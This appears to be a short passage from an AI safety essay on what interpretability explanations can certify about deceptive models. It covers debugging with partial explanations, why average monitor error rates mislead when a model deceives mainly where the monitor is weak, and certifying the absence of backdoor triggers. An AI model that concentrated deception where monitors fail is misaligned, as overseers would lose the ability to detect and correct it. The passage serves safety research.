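| Certifying absence | The model won't deceive anyone on any input in C | A bound on harmful behaviour for every input in C |

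An engineer debugging a model can use an explanation that is wrong in other cases. If she traces a false report to a mechanism, and the model stops making such reports when she disables that mechanism, she has learned something useful about those reports. But she can't infer that no other mechanism would produce them in different circumstances.

Average error rates are enough to evaluate a monitor if deception occurs at random among the inputs used to test it. But if a model deceives people mainly in situations where the monitor is weak, the relevant measure is the miss rate in those situations, so the requirement moves closer to worst-case faithfulness.

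The original argument applies fully only to certifying that a behavior is absent, such as showing that a model has no trigger, and even then the explanation may overstate the harm. A developer could also make a weaker claim, for example that deception occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million. Supporting that claim would require reliably estimating how often a rare event occurs under a stated distribution of conversations, and the claim would no longer hold if the distribution changed.
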